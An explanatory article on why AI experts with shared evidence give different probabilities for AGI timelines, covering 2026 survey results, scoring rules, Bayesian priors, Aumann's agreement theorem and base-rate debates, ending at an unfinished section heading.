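# Why experts with shared evidence hold different confidence levels about AI progress

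## What a confidence level is and how far apart the experts stand

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when artificial intelligence systems will reach particular levels of ability and how that will affect work, science and safety. The people who do it include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and generalist forecasters with no special training in AI. They usually state their views as probabilities, which differ widely even though most of these forecasters read the same papers and can try the same systems. Some expect AI to match skilled professionals at nearly all desk work within a few years, while others think that unlikely for decades.

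Philosophers and statisticians use the term "credence" for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a claim. A person's "timeline" for an AI milestone is forecasters' term for how that person spreads probability over the years when it could arrive.

### The 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence

The milestone people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, so anyone who runs a survey has to supply one. The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP's members answer a few forecasting questions about once a month.

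The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, based on human performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Second, it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a high bar, because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but fell short in one other desk job would not qualify.

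Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, the median expert put a 25% chance on it happening in 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. The panel's superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

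It is easy to misread the 2050 figure as an even chance of AGI by mid-century. The dates hold only in the worlds where AGI comes before 2100, so each has to be multiplied by 0.8. That leaves about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (Even this is rough, since the person with the median answer to one part need not have the median answer to the other.)

The Forecasting Research Institute has run later surveys. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarianism. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health, growth and life satisfaction, using answers collected up to 7 July 2026. Neither includes a new date for AGI, so the spring figures remain the panel's latest.

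### Who the experts are and where they part

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute built the panel to reach the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Over the first three surveys, in 2025, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 for superforecasters.

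Most of the people on the institute's lists never joined, and those who did were not a random sample. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The researchers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the original list on these traits and several others, including age, experience and education, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting would not correct the results, however, if the lab employees who agreed to answer think differently from those who declined.

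In the panel's summary, 2039 and 2065 are the medians of the early and late dates for AGI that individual experts gave. They show how unsure a typical expert is, but they don't measure how much the experts disagree. The summary would be the same if every expert had given exactly the three dates above.

Other LEAP questions show more directly how far apart experts are. In 2025 the institute asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a middle estimate of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less. It also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. For 2040 the median credence was 60%, with a quarter of experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030 the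 median was 20%, with a quarter of experts at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

Most of the disagreement is within professions rather than between them, for example between engineers and economists. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant.

The heads of the leading AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel's median expert, according to public statements that Murphy and colleagues collected. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that August that AGI might be five to ten years off, possibly nearer five. Elon Musk put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. These remarks come from interviews and posts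 and use no fixed definition, so they are not directly comparable to survey answers. But loose wording alone can't explain a gap of twenty years or more between a company head's expected date and the median expert's.

### How high a credence is and how firmly someone holds it

"Confidence" can mean how high a person's credence is. In this everyday sense, someone who gives AGI by 2050 a credence of 90% is more confident than someone who gives it 40%. The word can also mean how stable a credence is, so a person is confident *in* a credence if new evidence would not shift it much.

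Two credences can be equal in height but differ in firmness. Ann has watched a coin land a thousand times, with 500 heads. Ben has never seen it and has been told only that it may be bent, by any amount and in either direction. Both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence in light of new evidence, Ann's credence rises to about 50.5%, and Ben's rises to about 92% if he began by treating every degree of bend as equally likely. Ann's original credence was much firmer than Ben's, but nobody could have known that from the 50% each of them gave.

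Surveys about AI mostly record how high each expert's confidence is. When a question asks for a quantity or a date, as many of LEAP's do, panelists also give a range. A wide range is a sign of doubt, but it doesn't mean the expert will readily change their estimate. One LEAP expert wrote that "predicting when such breakthroughs come is notoriously difficult, hence broad confidence intervals". Someone who holds that view may keep the same wide range for years, even as impressive new models come out, because they think those models are weak evidence about when the next breakthrough will come.

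Two experts who disagree today might differ in their estimates, in how firmly they hold them, or in both. If one says 10% and the other 60%, a year of clear results should bring their estimates closer if both hold them loosely, but may change nothing if both hold them firmly.

### Calibration and scoring

A credence about a single event is hard to call right or wrong. Someone who gave 30% to an event that then happened was not wrong in the way that someone who said "never" was. People therefore usually assess many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they gave 70% come true, about 20% of the claims they gave 20% come true, and so on.

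A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasting researchers therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a number. These scores also reflect how well the forecaster distinguishes likely cases from unlikely ones.

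The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The score gives people a reason to report what they really think. Suppose a panelist's true credence is *q* and the panelist reports *p*. By the panelist's own lights the expected score is

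*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when the report is honest (*p* equals *q*) and grows as the report moves above or below the panelist's actual belief. A panelist who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.20 for reporting 100%, and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. The same forecast of 80% scores −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it does not. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is also lowest when *p* equals *q*. A panelist who believes 80% expects a score of about 0.50 for reporting 80% and 0.64 for reporting a bolder 95%.

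The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize extreme confidence differently when a forecast is wrong. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, and at 99.9% the score is 0.998, which is barely worse. The same increase in confidence raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so forecasters scored this way have a strong reason never to claim certainty.

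The institute uses the Brier score for questions answered with a probability. For ranges, it uses a related rule that penalizes a 25th percentile more for being too high than too low, and a 75th percentile more for being too low than too high. It bases prizes on the results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast gives a better chance of finishing first. A plainer problem for AGI forecasts is that no prize paid this decade can depend on what happens in 2065. To partly address this, the institute also asks about near-term events and studies whether accuracy on those goes with particular views about the long run.

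### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

An average confidence level of 50% can come from a group in which everyone is near 50%, or from one split evenly between people who are nearly sure a claim is true and people who are nearly sure it is false. Variance, the standard measure of spread, is much higher in the second group.

For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a group of people, the variance at the group's average credence equals the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across individuals, which measures how uncertain they are on average, plus the variance of *p* across individuals, which measures how much they disagree. All four groups below have an average credence of 50%.

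| Credences in the group | Doubt within people | Disagreement between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half say 40%, half say 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Half say 10%, half say 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Half say 0%, half say 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A newspaper that printed only the average would report the same number for all four groups. Unlike the unanimous group, the group split between 10% and 90% has a disagreement to explain, because each half thinks the other is badly wrong.

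Murphy and colleagues did the same kind of split for LEAP's questions about quantities. They fitted a smooth curve over all possible outcomes to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, pooled the curves, and divided the pool's variance into two parts. Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty this way, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

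When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, while the typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%. The typical expert's uncertainty was therefore nearly as wide as the disagreement among experts. How much of the variation comes from disagreement depends on the topic. It accounted for 59% on AI-discovered drugs in 2030 and 47% on driverless taxi rides.

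The half-and-half figure rests on the 2025 surveys and does not include the later question on AGI. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, but the experts gave no estimates beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles, so those values come from fitted curves. The experts' ranges may also be too narrow, a common error that psychologists call overprecision. If they widened their ranges to match what they know, the share that comes from each expert's own doubt would rise.

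If every LEAP expert adopted the panel's average view, about half of the spread would remain, because each expert is uncertain. The puzzle is the other half, which comes from experts reaching different answers to the same question.

### What it means to share evidence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes some of the disagreement over dates to differing definitions of AGI. But according to the review, much disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, and people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. This is a judgement of the field, not a measurement, but LEAP's results fit it. The institute shows all panelists the same background notes and, where it can, the same chart of past values.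 In mid-2025 they all saw that the best AI had solved 19% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. About a quarter of the experts then forecast that AI would solve 60% or less by the end of 2030, while 23% forecast at least 90%.

In their written explanations, some experts drew opposite lessons from the same few years. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Both were answering a question about scenarios for 2030. A flaw in its wording makes the numerical answers hard to interpret, but the experts' reasons are clear enough.

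"Shared evidence" here means published papers, test results, prices, and models that anyone can use. Experts who share this evidence may still have had different experiences. An engineer at a leading lab may have worked for months with a model that the public has not seen. An economist may have watched a dozen firms get little out of a tool that looked superb in a demonstration. Some LEAP members decline to answer certain questions because they have inside information. Some of the apparent disagreement over shared evidence could therefore come from differences in what people have seen.

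Private knowledge is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, at least within the panel. If it were, the industry members' forecasts should differ clearly from those of the professors and think-tank researchers, and as a group they hardly do. But only about a quarter of the industry members work at the five leading companies, and lab staff were among the least willing to take part. The comparison therefore does not include the people with the most private knowledge, and some of those, the company heads, are furthest from the median.

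Four explanations remain for why people who have seen the same published facts hold such different credences. They may start from different priors (the credences they held before seeing a piece of evidence), so the same evidence leaves them with different credences. They may use different base rates (how often something has happened in comparable past cases), because one person compares AI with electricity or the steam engine and another compares it with the last ten years of AI. They may differ in how willing they are to commit to a number, so one turns a hunch into "40%" while a colleague with a similar hunch stays near the conventional view or declines to answer. Or they may hold different accounts of how AI progress works, so one sees a test result as a step towards general ability and another sees the same result as a narrow skill that will not carry over to ordinary jobs.

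## Different starting probabilities

Two experts with different priors can read the same result, agree exactly on how strong the evidence is, and end up further apart than they were before. Different priors can therefore explain disagreement about AI without assuming that anyone made a mistake or missed a paper.

### Bayes' rule with two starting points

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. For a claim *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, the rule is

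*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not *H* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Clara gives a 1% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, and Dan gives 20%. A new model then finishes programming jobs that take a skilled person a week. Both think this was three times as likely to happen if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Clara's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Dan's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 40, although both updated correctly. To reach 50%, Dan would have needed a likelihood ratio of 4, and Clara would have needed 99.

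The gap does not grow forever. The table shows what happens if more evidence of the same strength keeps arriving.

| Pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3 | Clara | Dan | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 3% | 43% | 40 |
| 2 | 8% | 69% | 61 |
| 3 | 21% | 87% | 66 |
| 4 | 45% | 95% | 50 |
| 5 | 71% | 98% | 27 |
| 6 | 88% | 99% | 11 |

With enough evidence the priors stop mattering much, but the disagreement grows before it shrinks. The pieces of evidence also have to be independent. Five high test scores from the same model are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, so a year of impressive results may move people only a row or two down the table.

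Dan's odds are about 25 times Clara's in every row, because multiplying both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. So if experts give the evidence the same weight, the ratio between their final odds is also the ratio between their starting odds. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question for 2030, a quarter of experts gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more. Those cut-offs are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so under this assumption, experts at the two cut-offs started with odds that differed by a factor of nine. For 2040 the cut-offs were 30% and 81%, which gives a factor of about ten.

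A ninefold or tenfold difference between priors is plausible for an event with no close precedent. People build their priors in different ways, for instance from counts of past failures, and small differences in method can change a low probability tenfold. But the calculation doesn't show that priors are the cause. Some pair of priors would produce any two final credences, so this explanation can fit every disagreement. It also assumes that everyone gave the evidence the same weight, which is often untrue.

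### When the same result carries different weight

*Belief polarization is not always irrational*, by the psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), gives an example of two people drawing opposite conclusions from one observation. Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a lounge. Two spectators look at the board and agree that white is ahead. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. Both reason well, but they disagree about who is playing white, the background fact that links the evidence to their conclusions.

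Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became less convinced. Psychologists had usually treated this as a clear case of bias.

In one of Jern and colleagues' models, Bayes' rule produces the same pattern. A supporter gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. When the experts' consensus is right, a study reaches the correct answer 90% of the time. When the consensus is wrong, the researchers' bias pulls against the truth, and a study is equally likely to come out either way. One study for and one against is therefore more likely if the consensus is wrong (0.5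 × 0.5 = 0.25) than if it is right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Because the supporter thinks the experts lean against deterrence, evidence that the experts are wrong raises the supporter's credence in deterrence from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the opposite starting beliefs goes from 20% down to about 12%.

The two people in this model agree on how studies come about and differ only in their priors, one of which is about the experts. If only the truth about deterrence influenced the studies, both people's beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, and in about 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the set-up, the two people's beliefs moved in opposite directions and ended up further apart. The researchers do not claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned this way, only that the experiment can't rule it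 out.

Trust in a source can also change how far a report shifts people's beliefs without changing the direction. *Deliberation and confidence change* (Heinzelmann and Hartmann, 2022) uses a model in which a reliable speaker endorses a claim only if it is true, and an unreliable speaker endorses it at random. Suppose a company reports a breakthrough, and an unreliable company would do so half the time whether or not the breakthrough had happened. For someone who gives a 90% chance that the company is reliable, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. For someone who gives 20%, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If both started with a 20% credence in the breakthrough, they would end at 83% and 27% because they had different priors about the company's reliability.

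Standard Bayesian reasoning limits this kind of polarization. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a person's current credence must match their own estimate of what their credence will rationally be in the future. The death-penalty supporter can become more convinced by mixed studies, but must have thought beforehand that other results were possible and would have lowered their credence by enough to balance the increase. An AI sceptic breaks this rule if they can already tell that next year's models will leave them more sceptical, whatever the models do. Dorst thinks the rule is too strict and that polarization people can foresee is sometimes rational.

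### Aumann's agreement theorem

Clara and Dan have so far learned from results but not from each other. If Clara respects Dan's judgement, she should treat his 43% as evidence too. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have completely different private information and neither knows what the other's information is.

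The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Clara and Dan. Clara's private information narrows these down to a smaller group, and Dan doesn't know which one. Her credence must be the same in every group, say 40%, or it would not be common knowledge. If the claim has a 40% chance within each group, it has a 40% chance across all the situations. The same argument works for Dan, so his credence must also equal the claim's chance across all the situations. Since they share a prior, that chance is the same for both, so their credences must be equal.

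Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example that can be adapted to cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Clara learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Dan learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Clara's credence is 1/2, and Dan's is 1/3, because he can only rule out the 4. Each can work out the other's credence. But Dan thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Clara would not know whether he was at 1/3 or certain, so their credences are not common knowledge.

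Clara and Dan now take turns stating their probabilities. Clara says "a half". Dan learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same with any card. Dan says "a third", which shows that the card isn't the 4. Clara says "a half" again, but this time Dan does learn something, because if the card were the 3, Clara would now know it and would have said "zero". He rules out the 3 and raises his own probability to a half.

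The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are finitely many possible situations. The two people only have to announce their credences in turn, updating each time, and don't have to explain their reasons.

That leaves open how long the conversation would take. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that the number of bits two people need to exchange to get within a distance ε of each other, with high probability, grows only in proportion to 1/ε², regardless of how much each person knows. Aaronson had expected the conversation to take "far too long". Getting within 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 bits and getting within one point takes on the order of 10,000, leaving aside a constant that depends on how sure they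 want to be of success. The calculations are harder than exchanging the bits, and Aaronson's method for letting people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners is still far too slow to use. Even so, he concludes that complexity is not the main obstacle to agreement and that the more important question is where differences in priors come from.

People can also agree without being accurate. Suppose Clara and Dan each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the claim is that the two results match. Both say 50%, so they agree and learn nothing, although they could have settled the question by telling each other what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which reaching agreement also makes people accurate. Roughly, each person's information has to become less valuable once the other's is available. The coin example violates this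 condition because seeing one result is useless without seeing the other.

### Which assumptions fail among real experts

Real conversations differ from the ones in these theorems. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice replying that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If Alice and Bob were Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next answer to be 90% on average. It might be higher or lower, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't be able to predict which. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) says that people can easily make such predictions, both in ordinary life and in laboratory experiments. For example, if one person says a car is six years old and another says three, the second can usually predict that the first person's next estimate will still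 be above three.

So at least one of the assumptions must be false for real people, and common knowledge is an obvious candidate. A published survey median tells AI experts roughly where their colleagues stand, but not what each colleague concluded after seeing it. Experts also can't tell much from a bare number about how much evidence is behind it. Aumann describes two people who have each tossed the same coin several times without knowing how many tosses the other had. One starts with a 2/3 probability of heads and the other with 1/3. Each may reasonably give extra weight to their own tosses at first. Only further rounds of exchanging estimates would bring them together, and AI experts rarely go through even one.

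Experts may also doubt each other's reasoning. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence can still suspect each other of systematic bias. This can explain some disagreement, but Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts justify only small disagreements. If Clara thinks there is a 5% chance that Dan is confused or insincere, she has a reason to keep her estimate slightly different from his, but not forty points away.

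The common prior is the weakest assumption. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it problematic in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and observe that groups often fail to agree even after everyone has been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate. Aaronson thinks it is the wrong starting point. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience gives reason to expect two people to share a prior, but philosophers and economists disagree about whether they *ought* to.

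### Whether both priors can be reasonable

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that rational people with exactly the same information would have exactly the same credences. Philosophers call a similar view "uniqueness": for any body of evidence and any claim, a rational person can take only one attitude toward the claim. Roger White defended it in an influential 2005 paper. Permissivists believe that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. If uniqueness is true and Clara and Dan have the same total evidence, at least one of them is being irrational.

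In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to say that all but one camp must be irrational. A defender of uniqueness could reply with Alvin Goldman's point that two people almost never share *all* their evidence, because they have lived different lives. Schoenfield answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that palaeontologists can share. She adds that if the layout of someone's local supermarket counted as relevant evidence, it would be very hard to judge who is better informed about anything.

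She also finds uniqueness too precise to be plausible. It implies that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see how anyone could find out, by being rational, that the number is 28. Thomas Kelly, another permissivist, similarly argues that if a credence of 70% is the rational response to some evidence, uniqueness makes 71% irrational.

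White's main worry is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If the evidence allows someone either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random seems no worse than thinking the matter through. Schoenfield replies that people form beliefs using their own standards, which for a Bayesian include their priors, and that they expect those standards to lead them to the truth. The pill might give Clara the same answer as Dan, which she thinks is less likely to be accurate. So she has a reason to refuse it, even if she accepts that Dan is rational by his standards.

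Philosophers still disagree about permissivism. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count more than 80 papers on it since White's, and two of the three still reject it. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* challenges permissivists to explain when evidence leaves room for choice and when it doesn't. That question matters for AI forecasts because the examples that make permissivism attractive often involve small differences. It is much easier to accept that 70% and 71% are both reasonable than that 3% and 43% are. Even if both are reasonable, people in a dispute usually want to know which view is true, and not just whether everyone reasoned properly, as *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* points out.

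### Hanson's challenge to differing priors

Cowen and Hanson focus more on whether people who rely on differing priors are honest than on whether those priors are rational. They call people dishonest if they break standards they expect others to follow. They think most lasting disagreement comes from a prior belief that "I reason better than other people", combined with accidents in how each person first encountered a topic. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise such self-flattery in others, so by their own standards they shouldn't rely on it themselves. Cowen and Hanson suspect that self-deception keeps people from noticing that they break these standards.

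This conclusion about typical disagreements is tentative, and it doesn't show that any particular expert is fooling themselves. Some people do reason better than others. But the conclusion is a problem for a forecaster who discounts a colleague's number only because the colleague disagrees. When Cowen and Hanson asked academics about trying to disagree less, many said that doing so would itself feel dishonest or would destroy their identity.

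Hanson later made a more formal argument. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who put this down to different priors. He asks what each should think about how they came to have those priors. To represent this he introduces a "pre-prior", which describes what a person would believe before finding out which priors nature had given to whom. He then requires each person's prior to be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on that information:

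*q*(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*₁(*E*)

Here *q* is the first astronomer's pre-prior, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two astronomers' priors, and *E* is any event, such as the universe being finite. Suppose the first astronomer thinks the two were just as likely to have received each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. Then learning who got which prior gives the astronomer no information about the universe, so the left-hand side has the same value either way. But the right-hand side is the probability of *E* under whichever prior the first astronomer received, so both priors must give *E* the same probability. The astronomers can keep disagreeing only if each believes that their own prior came from a more reliable process than the other's.

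Most of the ways people get their priors probably don't make those priors more accurate. If optimism runs in families, for example, a brother may inherit it and his sister may not, but he was no more likely to inherit it if the future is going to be good. Someone who expects fast AI progress because they are "just an optimist about technology" would similarly struggle to explain why their temperament is a guide to what AI will do.

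*Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* discusses an objection to Hanson's condition. Someone born in the Dark Ages would probably have had much less rational beliefs, and it seems more natural to call those beliefs mistaken than to treat them as a correct update from the same pre-prior. Hanson accepts that a person who thinks this way doesn't meet his condition. He says he aimed only to show that people who are not crazy, and who all believe this about each other, can't use different priors as an excuse for agreeing to disagree. Aaronson rejects an earlier step in the argument. He says Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, but this doesn't give her a reason to adopt it. He thinks different priors are a large part of what makes Alice and Bob different people.

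Aaronson is right that logic doesn't force Alice to adopt Bob's prior. But an expert who wants others to rely on their forecast needs to explain why the source of their prior is a good guide to AI. If they cite years spent in a field where predictions get tested, they are offering evidence rather than just a prior.

### Giving weight to a peer

A more practical question is what Clara should do once she learns Dan's number. In 2007, Adam Elga proposed the "equal-weight view", that she should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as her own. A peer is someone she would have considered as likely as herself to be right if the two of them came to disagree.

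Even if Clara and Dan agree to split the difference between 3% and 43%, they could still disagree about where the middle is. The simple average is 23%. If they instead multiply their odds and take the square root, which treats a doubling of the odds as the same size of change at any level, they get about 13%.

Kelly objects that the equal-weight view pays too much attention to what people concluded and too little to the evidence. If Dan read the evidence well and Clara read it badly, meeting in the middle makes Dan's forecast worse for no good reason. But Clara and Dan each think they are the one who read it well. Elga allows that the view often has little force in big, messy disputes. Someone who disagrees with Clara about AGI may also disagree with her about how much today's models understand, how quickly companies will adopt them and what counts as a fair test. Clara thinks Dan is wrong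 about all of these, so she may never have considered him a peer on AGI. This is a reasonable response if she has grounds for her views on the other questions, but otherwise it is an easy way to ignore anyone who disagrees with her.

### Whether a prior is just evidence in disguise

Most experts have some evidence about AI before they form a view on it. By the time Clara says 1%, she may have spent twenty years watching impressive demonstrations turn into disappointing products. She can't list them all or say how much each one changed her view, so she calls the result her prior. Cowen and Hanson describe an extreme version of this idea, in which people who think they are questioning a prior are always questioning some sort of evidence. On this view, much of the apparent disagreement over shared evidence comes from evidence that experts haven't shared.

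Both possibilities can also be partly true. *What is a prior distribution* (Gelman, 2012) quotes a reader's comment that a prior should be consistent with what someone already knows, but that a range of priors will usually meet that condition. Clara's twenty years might rule out 30% but leave both 1% and 5% plausible.

Giving each expert the other's experience could help tell hidden evidence from a true difference in priors. Dan could spend a year with the companies whose projects disappointed Clara, and Clara could spend a year working with the models that impressed Dan. If the gap between them came from evidence that neither could put into words, Dan's odds should fall below 25 times Clara's. If it came from priors alone, both should react to the new experiences in the same way, and the factor of 25 should remain. They would have to write down in advance how strongly each possible outcome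 would count, because otherwise a remaining gap could also mean that they had interpreted the same experiences differently.

Asking Clara and Dan only to exchange numbers would be a weaker test. If Dan moves towards Clara's 1%, this shows that he *thinks* she knows something he doesn't, but he may be wrong. In a debate, each would also hear the other's arguments, but not the knowledge the other can't put into words. Sceptical and concerned forecasters still had different worldviews after a structured debate about AI, and this could therefore be due to different priors or to years of experience that neither side could pass on.

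## Different base rates

Priors often start as base rates. Someone who wants to know whether a new restaurant will last five years can look up what share of similar restaurants did. Those similar restaurants are the reference class. AGI has no past cases to count, so AI forecasters have to count something else, and they don't all count the same thing.

If one expert bases a forecast on the spread of electricity and another on the last two years of AI models, their forecasts can be decades apart even if they agree on every fact about both.

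### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo made a well-known case for base rates in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. When the members guessed how long they still needed, every answer fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member who knew most about such projects how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. This expert's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the team took another eight years to finish.

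Kahneman and Lovallo call the team's first guesses an inside view, because the members reasoned from their own plan and their progress so far. To take an outside view, they would have ignored those details and looked at how a set of similar cases turned out. The set was easy to choose in this example because the expert knew of many teams that had done the same kind of job and how their projects had ended, but people who forecast AGI have no such set of past cases.

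### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes. An insurer assessing a 22-year-old who has just started driving in a small village may know the accident rates for 22-year-olds, for new drivers and for villagers, and the three rates will differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But none of these three classes sits inside another, and the insurer may have no figures for new drivers who are 22 and live in villages. The narrowest possible class contains only this driver, who has no record yet.

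Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability has a version of it, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Devanesan (2023) applies the point to medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat the probability of an outcome for one patient as a credence, or degree of belief, partly to avoid difficulties of this kind. Devanesan replies that doctors must still decide which facts should constrain the credence, and that this again requires choosing a reference class.

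Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always relative to something. The driver has one chance of an accident as a 22-year-old and another as a villager, and neither is *the* chance. The figures therefore don't contradict each other, but the insurer still has to set a single price, and an AI expert answering a survey still has to give a single number.

### Five comparisons for AI

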